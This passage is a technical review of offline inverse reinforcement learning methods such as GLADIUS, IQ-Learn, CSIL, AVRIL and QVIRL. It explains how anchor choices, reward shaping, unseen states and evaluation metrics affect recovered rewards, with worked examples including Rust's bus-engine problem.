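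None of these methods needs a model of the transitions. (Van der Laan and colleagues gave all methods the true transition probabilities in one set of grid-world tests, but their algorithm does not require them.)

| Method | What selects the reward | Fits | Extra data | Actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep PQR* | Known reward of an anchor action | Policy, one regression per round for the anchor, reward | None | Finite in practice, since the anchor must recur | Error bound for each round |
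| Van der Laan and colleagues | Known average reward under weights μ | One classifier, one regression per round | None | Finite or continuous | Error of order 1/√n for parametric classes, given coverage and completeness |
| Kang and colleagues | Known reward of an anchor action | Two networks trained in alternation | None | Finite | Convergence to the true Q-function under the conditions above |
| Chen and colleagues | Absorbing states at zero and a squared penalty | Diffusion policy, Q, V, offset, V again, reward | Transitions from a reference policy | Continuous | Correct Q up to a constant per state, if the slopes match exactly |

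### What happens when the anchor reward is wrong?

Kang and colleagues remark that the analyst can choose the anchor and its reward arbitrarily, because the choice doesn't change the expert's policy. Van der Laan and colleagues call the normalization a substantive modelling choice, and it does matter to anyone who wants to predict behaviour in changed circumstances.

The equation for the soft value shows how a mistake spreads. If the assumed anchor reward is too high by e(s), then

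ΔV(s) = e(s) + γ E[ΔV(s′) | s, a₀].

The error accumulates along the path an agent would follow by always taking the anchor. Kang and colleagues simulate a version of Rust's bus-engine problem that makes a good test case. Mileage is measured on a scale from 1 to 20. Each period, a manager either maintains an engine, at a cost equal to its mileage, or replaces it, at a cost of 5. Maintenance adds between 1 and 4 to the mileage, up to 20, and replacement resets it to 1. The discount factor is 0.95.

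Suppose replacement is the anchor and the analyst sets its reward to 0 instead of −5. The error is 5 in every state, so V is too high by 5/0.05 = 100, but every recovered reward is too high by 100 − 95 = 5. Because the buses run forever, this constant doesn't change any comparison between policies, even if the dynamics change.

Now suppose the analyst assumes that replacing an engine always costs 5, but it really costs 7 when the mileage is above 10. V is then 2 too high above a mileage of 10 and correct below it, because replacement returns the bus to a state where the assumption is right. Maintaining an engine at exactly 10 always takes it above 10, so the recovered reward for doing so is too low by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The analyst would conclude that maintenance suddenly becomes expensive at that mileage, although only replacement above 10 costs more than assumed.

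The same mistake is worse with maintenance as the anchor. Suppose the analyst overstates the reward for maintenance by 2 above a mileage of 10 and is right elsewhere. An engine that is only maintained never returns to low mileage, so above 10 the error in V grows to 2/0.05 = 40. At a mileage of 1 the error is about 32, because continued maintenance will soon take the bus above 10. The recovered reward for replacing a worn engine is therefore too high by 40 − 0.95 × 32, or about 9.6, which is nearly twice the true cost of replacement.

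An anchor that resets the state is therefore safer than one that lets the agent drift, as long as the analyst knows its reward equally well. Econometricians also like reset actions because, according to Kang and colleagues, they can remove the need to simulate the future when estimating values.

A wrong anchor cannot be detected from the demonstrations, so checking it requires other data, such as the reward of a second action in even a few states. In the bus example, one invoice for maintenance at a mileage of 10 would be enough to reveal the discrepancy of 1.9.

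## What reward is assigned where there are no data?

A trained network returns a number for any state and action, including those the expert never met. To compute a reward, the inverse Bellman equation needs Q(s,a), the states that may come next and the soft values of those states. A fixed dataset can leave several gaps:

- The expert visited the state but never took the action.
- The expert never visited the state.
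- The next state, or the expert's choice there, is missing, because the recording stopped or because nobody tried the action and there is no model to predict its result.

Most uses of a recovered reward involve actions or states that are missing from the demonstrations. A planner looking for a better route has to consider actions the expert avoided, and an agent in a changed environment reaches states the expert never saw.

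### How does a poorly covered next state affect the reward?

Write Q̂ and V̂ for the estimates, and Q and V for the expert's values under the chosen normalization. Subtracting the true inverse Bellman equation from the estimated one gives

r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = [Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)] − γ E[V̂(s′) − V(s′)],

and therefore

|reward error| ≤ |error in Q(s,a)| + γ E|error in V(s′)|.

The reward of a state-action pair that appears a million times in the data can thus be wrong because the data poorly cover the expert's choices at the next state. Suppose the two-state example has plenty of data on A but very little on B, so the estimates are right except for action y in B, whose true Q-value is 0. If the network estimates y's Q-value as 3, the soft value of B rises from 1.313 to 3.127, and the implied reward for "go" falls from 0 to −1.63. If it estimates −3, the soft value falls only to 1.018, and the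 implied reward rises to 0.27.

Overestimating a Q-value does more damage than underestimating it because the largest Q-values dominate a log-sum-exp. This is one reason to push down the values of unseen actions, as conservative penalties do. The likelihood term already does this in states where the dataset records an action, but it has no effect on a state that appears only as the last s′ of a recording, because no action is recorded there.

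### Did the episode end, or only the recording?

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to zero for a transition that really ends an episode, because there is no next value to subtract.

A recording that stops early differs from a true ending because the expert would have kept acting. If the recording in the example stops on arrival in B and the software treats this as an ending, "go" gets a reward of 1.182 instead of 0. The error is γV(s′), which can be very large in long tasks. If an expert balances a pole for a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the ordinary value is 100 at every step. If the Q-values are right but the software treats a time limit as an ending, the last recorded action gets a reward of 100 instead of 1.

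If the dataset includes the last state, we can evaluate V̂ there, although this relies on extrapolation because the expert's next choice is missing. If the dataset doesn't include the last state, it is safest to leave the transition into it out of every calculation that needs V(s′), though the likelihood term can still use that transition.

### What can we infer about an avoided action?

If the expert visited a state n times and never took action a, the probability of a is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, assuming that the visits are independent. With 300 visits this bound is 1%, so under the Boltzmann rule Q(s,a) is at least 4.6 below V(s). The data don't limit how much lower Q(s,a) could be.

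The upper limit applies to the Q-value, not the reward. Suppose a driver never steers off the road. Leaving the road may be unpleasant in itself, or it may be harmless but lead to a ditch. Both explanations give the same low Q-value. To tell them apart, we would need to know where the action leads and how much the expert values that place, and demonstrations that stay on the road contain neither.

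For a state that the expert never visited, there isn't even an upper limit on any action's Q-value relative to the others.

### Letting a network extrapolate

The simplest option is to evaluate the Q-network at the new state and action, but the inverse Bellman equation also needs the next state to give a reward. For this reason, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) argue in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an offline method with an implicit reward can evaluate that reward only at points in the demonstrations, and even there only approximately.

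With a simulator we could obtain the next state, but both Q-values would still depend on how the network extrapolates. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) describes how this can affect policies with continuous actions. The usual networks have no defined behaviour away from the data and typically push the action to its limit, for example full torque. The log-probabilities then strongly favour some actions only because of the architecture.

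A separate reward network, such as the one in deep inverse Q-learning or the last stage of Chen and colleagues' method, predicts the reward from s and a alone, so we can query it without a next state. We train it on the implied rewards of recorded transitions, which also averages out the noise from random next states. This approach assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards. That is often more plausible than assuming they have similar Q-values, since two similar stretches of road can lead to very different places.

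However, the assumption is about the true reward, and the network may be learning a shaped one. If the normalization leaves some future value in the reward, as log π(a|s) does, two similar stretches of road will have different implied rewards when they lead to different places. A network given only the local road then learns an average reward over the destinations in the data and applies it to new roads.

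### Restricting what the reward can depend on

A stronger assumption can determine the reward exactly for some state-action pairs that have no data. If the reward depends only on the state, an action the expert avoided has the same reward as the action the expert took in that state. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w·f(s,a), the rewards of the recorded pairs determine the reward of any new pair whose features are a linear combination of theirs.

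When the reward is linear in the features, the demonstrations do not determine it for state-action pairs whose feature vectors lie outside the span of the recorded ones. If every demonstration took place in dry weather, the feature "ice on the road" was always zero, and any weight on it fits equally well. A regression that favors small weights will set this one to zero, so ice will have no effect on the recovered reward. A simple calculation can show whether a new feature vector lies in the span before anyone uses the reward. With a neural network, there is no such clear boundary between interpolation and guesswork.

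### Making the reward return to zero

Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL) is designed to give a chosen value, zero, away from the data. Watson and colleagues start with a prior policy p(a|s), usually uniform, and a soft expert whose entropy bonus is replaced by a penalty for departing from the prior. At temperature τ, the expert's policy is then

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ).

Solving for Q and applying the inverse Bellman equation gives

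r(s,a) = τ log[π(a|s)/p(a|s)] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The last two terms are reward shaping, so CSIL drops them and uses only the log-ratio as its "coherent" reward. With a uniform prior over a finite set of actions and τ = 1, this reward is the log-probability reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. Computing it requires only a cloned policy, not the next state.

Watson and colleagues intend the reward to be at least zero for recorded state-action pairs, negative for untaken actions in recorded states, and zero for every action in unseen states. The first condition suits an expert who nearly always takes the same action. In the two-state example, the expert takes "stop" 45% of the time, but "stop" gets a reward of −0.095 because a uniform prior gives it a probability of 50%.

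With a table of states, we can get the return to zero by adding imaginary observations from the prior to the counts:

π(a|s) = (n(s,a) + c p(a|s)) / (n(s) + c),

where n(s,a) and n(s) are the recorded counts and c is the weight of the prior. In an unseen state both counts are zero, so π equals p and the log-ratio is zero. Now suppose that there are five actions, c = 1 and the expert took the same action on all 10 visits to a state. That action gets a reward of 1.53, and each of the others gets −log 11, or −2.40. After 1,000 visits the first number has risen only to 1.61, but the others have dropped to −6.91. The penalty for an untaken action therefore measures how much data we have as well as how strongly the expert avoids it.

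Continuous states need a special policy network, because an ordinary one does not return to its prior far from the data. Watson and colleagues give the network a wide last layer with periodic activations and put a normal distribution on that layer's weights. This approximates a stationary Gaussian process, a model whose predictions have the same mean and spread everywhere until data change them locally. Far from the demonstrations, the action distribution is then approximately the prior and the reward is close to zero. Errors can still draw a learner to states where the reward is too high, so the full method also adjusts the reward on new data during training.

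After cloning, CSIL improves the policy by reinforcement learning on the coherent reward at a lower temperature, because the cloned policy is already optimal for this reward at the original temperature. If the expert's usual actions have positive rewards and unfamiliar states have none, an agent that drifts away from the expert's states earns more reward by returning to them.

This rule is sensible for imitation, but the zeros are not estimates of the expert's reward. A log-ratio of zero for every action means that the expert would choose at random in that state, which a competent expert probably would not do, even in an unfamiliar one. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), which adapts CSIL to larger pretrained policies, repeats the theorem that the coherent reward is a shaped version of the true reward and has the same optimal policy. The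 theorem assumes that the reward is computed from the expert's policy in every state. Where the prior replaces that policy, the result is a shaped version of some other reward.

A reward of zero also affects the agent's behavior in tasks that end. Watson and colleagues found that CSIL was at first badly suited to robot tasks such as picking up an object, because its mostly positive rewards encouraged the agent to keep going rather than finish. They subtracted an upper bound on the log-ratio to make the rewards negative. With five actions and τ = 1, this lowers the reward of an unseen state from 0 to −1.61.

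### How well did the coherent reward work offline?

A small test with known dynamics shows the benefit of returning to the expert's states. The environment had one starting state, one goal and one forbidden state with a large penalty. Without wind, behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn and CSIL all matched the expert's score of 1.237. When Watson and colleagues added a random wind that none of the policies had trained with, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL scored 0.044, and cloning and IQ-Learn both scored 0.002.

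The larger offline tests used simulated walking and running robots. The learner had the expert's demonstrations and a separate log of other transitions from the D4RL benchmark, which is easier than learning from demonstrations alone, but no method solved the tasks with only a few demonstrations. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between the log and the demonstrations. If most logged transitions are far from the expert's states, their rewards are close to zero and the learner gets little guidance from them.

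With more demonstrations, CSIL performed reasonably well, and in some environments it beat conservative Q-learning trained on the true reward. Part of this performance came from the cloned policy that CSIL starts with, although further training improved on that policy in some cases. As in the SPOIL tests, the comparison used each method's best performance during training. DemoDICE and SMODICE, which train a classifier to tell expert data from other data, did well with few demonstrations but gained less from additional ones.

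### Adding transitions from weaker demonstrators

The inverse Bellman equation holds for every action, whoever took it. Transitions from a novice or a random policy can therefore supply the missing next states for actions the expert avoided, but not the values of those states, because they do not show how the expert would act there.

*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) fills in the missing rewards by assuming that the behaviour of more skilled demonstrators deserves higher reward. Its demonstrations are divided into sets by the demonstrators' expertise, with few expert demonstrations and many weaker ones. It gives the expert set the largest weight and uses an IQ-Learn objective to match the weighted mixture of the sets' occupancy measures. Since the small expert set could still have too little influence, SPRINQL also constructs a reference reward r̄(s,a), which is higher for state-action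 pairs that appear in better sets and zero for pairs that appear in none. It then replaces IQ-Learn's penalty, which pulls every reward towards zero, with the average of (r − r̄)², which pulls each reward towards its reference value.

This encourages the learner to assign higher values to the expert's states than to a novice's. But the reference depends on who visited a state-action pair, not on what happened there. Suppose only novices got stuck in snow. The reference then gives the same low reward to the mistake that put them there and to the skilful manoeuvre that got them out.

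The new penalty also breaks a convenient property of IQ-Learn, which is that the Boltzmann policy for Q solves the inner minimization. Hoang and colleagues restore it by optimizing a lower bound. Including the discount, they replace the squared difference by

(Q − r̄)² + γ² E[V(s′)]² + 2γ max(r̄ − Q, 0) E[V(s′)].

The replacement penalty equals the original if Q is no larger than r̄. Otherwise it drops a negative term, so the penalty is too large. The effect can be severe in long tasks with positive rewards, where Q is normally much larger than any single reward. Suppose there is a single state with one action, a reference reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. The right Q-value is 100, for which the original penalty is zero. The rest of the objective does not depend on Q here, so the optimum is where the replacement is smallest, at Q = 1. The implied reward is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. This is conservative,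 as Hoang and colleagues intend, but it no longer has the scale of the reference reward. The high correlations they report with true rewards would not reveal this, because correlation does not depend on scale.

### Learning the dynamics when decisions to stop are rare

In an optimal stopping problem, the expert decides at each step whether to continue or to stop for good, such as whether to keep a machine running or shut it down. *DO-IQS* (Kuchko, 2025) adapts IQ-Learn to such problems. Continuing in state s gives a gain g(s), and stopping gives G(s).

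Stopping is a true termination, so G(s) equals Q(s,stop) and can be computed without a next state. But each recording contains at most one stop, so 100 recordings of 50 decisions contain at most 100 stops among 5,000 decisions. The stops also cluster where the expert's paths crossed the boundary, and other parts of the boundary may have none.

This sparsity affects all the values. Under the Boltzmann rule,

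V(s) = G(s) − log π(stop|s),

so even an analyst who knew G exactly would have to estimate the logarithm of a very small probability wherever the expert almost always continues.

Kuchko oversamples the rare decisions, which makes the boundary easier to locate but changes the reward. If we include each stop 49 times to balance the two classes, a flexible model multiplies the odds of stopping by 49, which adds log 49, or 3.9, to the estimated advantage of stopping. We would have to subtract this before computing gains. Kuchko argues that the stopping region is unique but the gains are not, and so evaluates the region instead, using a classification score that weights both decisions equally.

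DO-IQS also learns a model of the dynamics together with Q, which supplies next states without access to the environment and allows an average over several of them. A model has its own error, which adds at most

γ × (the probability that the model misplaces) × (the range of V̂)

to the error in the reward. If values range from 0 to 100 and the model sends 1% of the probability to the wrong states, the reward can be wrong by almost 1. In places without transitions, the model has to extrapolate too.

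DO-IQS also adds a running total of past gains to the state, because Kuchko thinks the decision to stop depends on it. In the standard problem it doesn't, because experts keep their past gains whether they stop or continue. Those gains therefore cancel when the two options are compared. The total is useful if the payoff for stopping depends on the history.

### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards

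Bayesian methods report how uncertain the reward is, instead of giving a single value. They update a prior distribution over rewards with the demonstrations to obtain a posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly usually means solving a planning problem for each of thousands of trial rewards. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this in approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), which needs only demonstrations.

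AVRIL has two networks. An encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the reward, which we write as q, and the other network outputs Q-values. For each recorded transition followed by action a′, training maximizes the sum of three terms:

- the log-probability of the expert's action under the Boltzmann rule;
- minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, a standard normal distribution;
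- λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)).

The last term links the networks by requiring the encoder to give a reasonably high density to the temporal difference Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′). This difference is a one-sample implied reward, computed from the recorded next action and ordinary values that don't include entropy. Chan and van der Schaar show that if the encoder's mean equals the average temporal difference, the divergence term becomes half the squared implied reward plus a term for the variance. So AVRIL, like IQ-Learn, selects among rewards by penalizing large ones.

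The encoder can estimate the reward at any state without needing a successor. In a grid-world test, its standard deviation was high roughly where the expert had not been. More data usually reduce the uncertainty about an estimate, but here all three terms appear once for each transition, so for a given temporal difference, the best variance is the same whether a pair was recorded once or 1,000 times. When the temporal difference is zero, that variance is 1 − λ for λ below 1 and falls to zero at λ = 1. AVRIL's variance can therefore be used to distinguish visited states from unvisited ones, but at visited states its size depends heavily on λ, which the analyst chooses.

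Bajgar and colleagues observed this sensitivity in a 3 × 3 grid, using a version of AVRIL with known dynamics. Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 made the posterior essentially the same as the prior, and raising it to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to less than 0.001 in eight of the nine states. They attribute the excessive confidence to AVRIL's use of a single estimate of Q, which ignores uncertainty about the expert's values.

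### AVRIL's test on intensive-care records

Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL mainly to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with one decision per patient per day. One task was to predict whether doctors would put the patient on a ventilator, and the other combined this decision with antibiotic treatment. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both tasks. The differences between methods were small, though. In the ventilator task, the area under the ROC curve (a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases) ranged from 0.904 to 0.920 across methods.

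Predicting held-out actions tests only the policy. So does a second check, in which a new policy trained on AVRIL's reward predicted the doctors' actions nearly as well as AVRIL did.

The learned reward looked plausible. With the other measurements held at their averages, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average, and in a linear reward that depended only on the state, blood pressure had the largest weight. But a cloned policy's log-odds of ventilation would also rise as oxygen fell, because doctors ventilate patients with low oxygen. Part of the reward curve may also be the encoder's extrapolation, since the records probably contain few patients with very low oxygen who are average in every other respect.

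### Carrying uncertainty from Q to the reward

QVIRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, models uncertainty about the Q-values and derives uncertainty about the reward from it. It assumes that the expert chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann rule to hard-max Q-values. For each state-action pair, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers). Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. Together, the means, standard deviations and correlations define a joint normal distribution over any set of Q-values.

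The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, but QVIRL approximates it by a normal variable, taking the actions two at a time. The reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) then has a normal distribution too. With one next state, its variance is

Var(Q(s,a)) − 2γ Cov(Q(s,a), V(s′)) + γ² Var(V(s′)).

The same error decomposition can be written in terms of variances. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that the standard deviation is 0.5 for Q(s,a) and 10 for V(s′) at a poorly covered successor. If the two are independent, the reward's standard deviation is 9. The covariance also matters. If both standard deviations are 10, the reward's is 13.5 when the values are independent but only 1.7 when their correlation is 0.99. Demonstrations often determine differences between values much better than their level, so a method that ignored the correlations would greatly overstate the reward's uncertainty.

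When transitions are random, using one sampled successor in this formula also overstates the uncertainty. For example, averaging over two equally likely successors with independent errors would halve the variance of the next value.

Training maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions, with a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior. In a finite problem with known dynamics, the penalty covers every state and action. In continuous problems, it covers only the available transitions, and the analyst again has to choose its weight. Bajgar and colleagues note that the posterior is trained only where there are data, and recommend adding transitions from other sources. With demonstrations alone, both the reward and its reported uncertainty are extrapolations in unseen states.

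A prior can supply a reward wherever data are missing, but its influence may not fade as the data grow. Suppose we know the soft expert's policy exactly in the two-state example and give each of the four rewards an independent standard normal prior. The posterior means and standard deviations are then 0.40 ± 0.64 for x, −0.60 ± 0.64 for y, 0.23 ± 0.76 for "stop" and −0.23 ± 0.76 for "go". The difference between x and y is exactly 1, as it should be, but more demonstrations would not narrow any of these ranges.

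Caution about unseen states can also make a good policy look worse than it is. In grid worlds with 64 states, Bajgar and colleagues' demonstrations covered at most 25, and many of the others might have had negative rewards according to a reference posterior. The truly optimal policy need not avoid those states. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 100 under the true reward, the optimal policy had an expected score of 64 under the posterior, compared with 112 for the policy that maximized the posterior mean.

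### What has to come from outside the demonstrations?

If no recorded action can lead to a state u, the reward can be shaped with Φ(u) = c and Φ = 0 everywhere else. This adds c to the reward of every action in u. It also changes the reward of every action that might lead to u, including actions in u that may stay there, by −γc times the probability of reaching u. The rewards of all recorded pairs stay the same, and so does the expert's behaviour in every state. The shaped reward therefore fits the data equally well whether c is −1,000 or 1,000.

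A known reward for one action in u would determine c. A restriction to features that also occur in the recorded states could also determine c, if the restriction is true. A prior or a penalty also selects a value for c, but without any evidence about u.

If the expert is still available, uncertainty estimates can show where new demonstrations would be most useful. In a simulated moon-landing task, QVIRL learned much faster when Bajgar and colleagues used its uncertainty to choose the expert's starting states than when they chose them at random. Demonstrations from u would fill two of the gaps by showing what the expert does there and where those actions lead, but they would still leave c undetermined.

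## How accurate are recovered rewards when the true reward is known?

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward, so they can train an expert on it, hide it from the method under test and then compare it with the recovered reward. But rewards that differ only by shaping fit the demonstrations equally well, and measures of accuracy differ in how they treat shaping, so the same recovered reward can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

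### What can each measure detect?

The simplest measure is the correlation between recovered and true rewards over a sample of steps. Pearson's coefficient is 1 if one reward is an increasing linear function of the other, and Spearman's is 1 if both rank the steps in the same order. Neither depends on the unit of reward or on a constant added to every step's reward. But shaping changes rewards by different amounts in different states, so it can lower both coefficients.

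EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) and STARC (standardized reward comparison) are distances designed to ignore shaping. EPIC first replaces the reward of each transition with

r(s,a,s′) − r̄(s) + γ r̄(s′) − γ r̄,

where r̄(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and r̄ is the average over all states. Any shaping term Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) cancels out of this expression. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between two rewards adjusted in this way, their distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The random landings include transitions that could never happen, where a recovered reward may have meaningless values. STARC uses the real dynamics instead. It can, for example, convert each reward into an action's advantage over random behaviour, rescale the results to a common size and measure the remaining difference.

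Because both distances ignore shaping, they also miss some errors. IQ-Learn's reward for a transition equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′), which is a shaped version of log π(a|s). Both distances therefore give it the same score as the log-probabilities of an identical cloned policy. They measure how well a method learned the policy, but not whether its state values are correct.

Another test is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and score its behaviour with the true reward. This test can't detect shaping in the original environment, which was also the weakness of the Objectworld results. If the dynamics change before training, however, shaping can affect the agent's decisions.

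The two-state example shows how the measures give conflicting results. For each reward listed, the table gives the Pearson correlation with the true reward, weighting the four state-action pairs equally, and the first action of an agent that maximizes the listed reward. In one changed environment, the road to B is closed, so "go" ends the episode. In the other, the agent gets a second turn in B.

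| Reward | Correlation | Original environment | Road closed | Second turn in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | stop | stop | go |
| log π | 0.56 | stop | go | stop |
| Q in B raised by 10 | 0.34 | stop | stop | go |
| Zero average | 0.96 | stop | stop | go |
| Anchors "go" and x | 0.61 | stop | stop | stop |
| Squared penalty, policy held fixed | 0.78 | stop | stop | go |

All of these rewards have a STARC distance of zero from the true one and pass the test in the original environment. The reward with the lowest correlation leads to the right decision after both changes, while log π has a higher correlation but leads to the wrong decision both times. The reward with "go" and x as anchors passes one transfer test and fails the other, so testing in a single changed environment can't establish that a reward is right.

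### IQ-Learn's correlations

In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported these Pearson correlations between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true ones:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 0.99 |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot | 0.86 |
| Pong, an Atari game | 0.67 |

The Hopper figure compares the total rewards of whole episodes, after training with 10 demonstrations. On the same task, GAIL scored 0.90 and SQIL scored 0.72. SQIL assigns rewards of 1 to the expert's transitions and 0 to the learner's instead of inferring them.

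Episode totals hide most of the effect of shaping. Over an episode of T steps, the shaping terms add up to

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} [Φ(s_t) − γΦ(s_{t+1})] = Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s_T) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} Φ(s_t).

With γ = 0.99, only 1% of the value of each intermediate state is left, but the remainder can still be large over a long episode. If Φ averages 10 over 1,000 steps, the remainder is about 100. However, it then grows roughly in proportion to episode length, as the true total reward does in many locomotion tasks, so it need not lower the correlation.

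Suppose a walking robot alternates between a push, which has a true reward of 1, and a swing, which has a true reward of 0. Let Φ be 0 before a push and 2 before a swing. The recovered reward is then 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98 for a push and 2 for a swing. Across individual steps, the recovered and true rewards have a correlation of −1. But the recovered rewards for a full cycle add up to 1.02, close to the true total of 1, so across episodes with different numbers of full cycles, the recovered and true totals have a correlation of 1. If a change to the robot made it possible to swing repeatedly without pushing, an agent trained on the recovered reward would learn to keep swinging.

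A correlation of 0.99 between episode totals would not reveal whether IQ-Learn's Hopper reward is wrong at individual steps. A high correlation is also easy to get on Hopper. The true reward includes a bonus for every step on which the robot stays healthy, and an episode ends when it falls, so the totals depend heavily on the episode's length.

CartPole's true reward is 1 at every step, so a correlation between individual steps is undefined. The reported 0.99 must therefore come from episode totals, which equal episode lengths. Any constant positive reward would give a correlation of 1 on these totals, even if the method had learned nothing about balancing a pole. For LunarLander, Half-Cheetah and Pong, the paper does not say whether the correlations compare steps or totals.

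The paper also does not specify which of the five runs were offline. Its offline benchmark included CartPole and LunarLander, but its imitation results for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Pong came from training with access to the environment. The correlations for those three tasks are therefore probably online results, and none of the five correlations is clear evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

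Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with maximum-entropy IRL on a small grid world, where both methods could use tables. The two recovered very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast because it didn't have to recalculate soft values for each trial reward. The agreement is a useful check of the implementation, but it doesn't show that either method found the true reward, since both may have resolved the ambiguity in a similar way. The tabular version of IQ-Learn was also a modified form of value iteration, which normally requires known transition probabilities.

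### GLADIUS and the size of the error

Kang and colleagues used a stricter measure in their simulations of the bus-engine problem. For each of the expert's decisions, they computed the error in the recovered reward as a percentage of the true reward, then averaged these percentages. This measure detects rewards that have the wrong scale, are off by a constant or include any shaping. It works here because no true reward is close to zero.

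Each simulated bus started at a mileage of 1 and ran for 100 periods. Kang and colleagues trained the methods on 80% of the buses and tested them on the rest. Two of the baselines, Rust's original method and maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), were given the exact transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. SAmQ, which groups similar states to simplify the problem, was given neither. The table shows the average percentage errors.

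| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust | ML-IRL | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.92 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.55 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.43 | out of memory | 119.18 | 46.45 |

In this independent offline test, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very poorly. Its error was above 100%, which is the error from estimating every reward as 0, and a hundredfold increase in data did not help. Every true reward in this problem is negative. IQ-Learn's penalty pulls its estimates towards zero and can leave some positive, and a positive estimate of a negative reward always has an error above 100%.

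Kang and colleagues attribute the failure to IQ-Learn not ensuring that the Bellman equation holds. However, every Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation for its own implied reward, which need not be the true one. GLADIUS avoids this problem by using the known reward of an anchor action, and an error as small as 0.12% would be impossible if that anchor reward were badly wrong. IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning are not given this reward, so the comparison measures the value of knowing it as well as the quality of the algorithms. A fairer comparison would use the same anchor to compute the reward from the policy that IQ-Learn found.

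A percentage error can also be large when the mistake is harmless. For example, setting the anchor reward for replacement to 0 instead of −5 does not change any comparison between policies, but it would give a 500% error in the reward for maintaining an engine at a mileage of 1.

The average error also depends on where the expert spends time. In one set of results for 1,000 buses, about 71% of the maintenance decisions were at a mileage of 1, where GLADIUS recovered the reward almost exactly.

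| Mileage | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance decisions | 7,994 | 1,409 | 274 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward | −1 | −2 | −5 | −7 | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| GLADIUS | −1.000 | −1.935 | −4.966 | −6.769 | −7.633 | −8.497 | −9.361 |
| ML-IRL | −1.013 | −2.026 | −5.065 | −7.091 | −8.104 | −9.117 | −10.130 |

Weighting the errors by the number of decisions gives about 0.5% for GLADIUS and 1.3% for ML-IRL. If we weight mileages 1 to 10 equally, GLADIUS's error rises to 2.7% and ML-IRL's stays at 1.3%, so the ranking reverses. Kang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their method could beat baselines that had more information.

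Above a mileage of 6, GLADIUS's estimates follow a nearly straight line that falls by 0.86 per unit of mileage instead of 1. The error is mild because the true cost happens to be linear. If maintenance suddenly became more expensive at a mileage of 9, GLADIUS could not recover that jump from the data. The error could matter if replacement became more expensive, because a manager would then keep engines longer, and they would reach mileages that the original data hardly cover.

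Kang and colleagues also added variables that affected neither the rewards nor the mileage, without indicating which variables were irrelevant. With two such variables, GLADIUS's error was 1.24% and SAmQ's was 1.79%. With five, the errors were 2.51% and 2.77%. IQ-Learn's error was 112% with two and 192% with five.

### The loop-free method, step by step

Chen and colleagues compared recovered and true rewards on the same state-action samples, which avoids the problem with episode totals. They used three mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Within each task, every method had the same number of demonstrations, from 19 in the kitchen to 2,000 in each maze.

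The loop-free method's Pearson correlations ranged from 0.67 in the kitchen to 0.84 in the largest maze and averaged 0.77. Its Spearman correlations averaged 0.85. On each measure, it scored highest on five of the six tasks. Its Pearson correlation on Push-T was 0.72, lower than the 0.83 scored by DIFO, an adversarial method that uses diffusion models.

IQ-Learn's recovered rewards had average correlations of 0.53 (Pearson) and 0.64 (Spearman) with the true rewards. These are much lower than the correlations in the IQ-Learn paper but don't contradict them, because the tasks are different and rewards at individual steps are harder to match than totals. Chen and colleagues ran IQ-Learn with access to the environment, so these are not offline results. The loop-free method was trained offline, using a second dataset from a reference policy.

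An average correlation of 0.77 is encouraging, but a reward with that correlation can still be substantially wrong. In the two-state example, the reward selected by the squared penalty has a correlation of 0.78, yet it makes "stop" only 0.25 better than "go" instead of 1. The loop-free method also uses a squared penalty to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour. Its correlations show that this choice worked fairly well in these six tasks, but not that the demonstrations determined the reward.

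Chen and colleagues also trained new agents on the recovered rewards. With the default settings, the agents succeeded in 98% of attempts in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest. The correlations in those mazes were 0.83, 0.76 and 0.84, so the largest maze had the highest correlation but the lowest success rate. Small errors in the reward may add up over a longer route, or the agent may have failed to learn a difficult maze from an adequate reward. Training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget would help separate these explanations.

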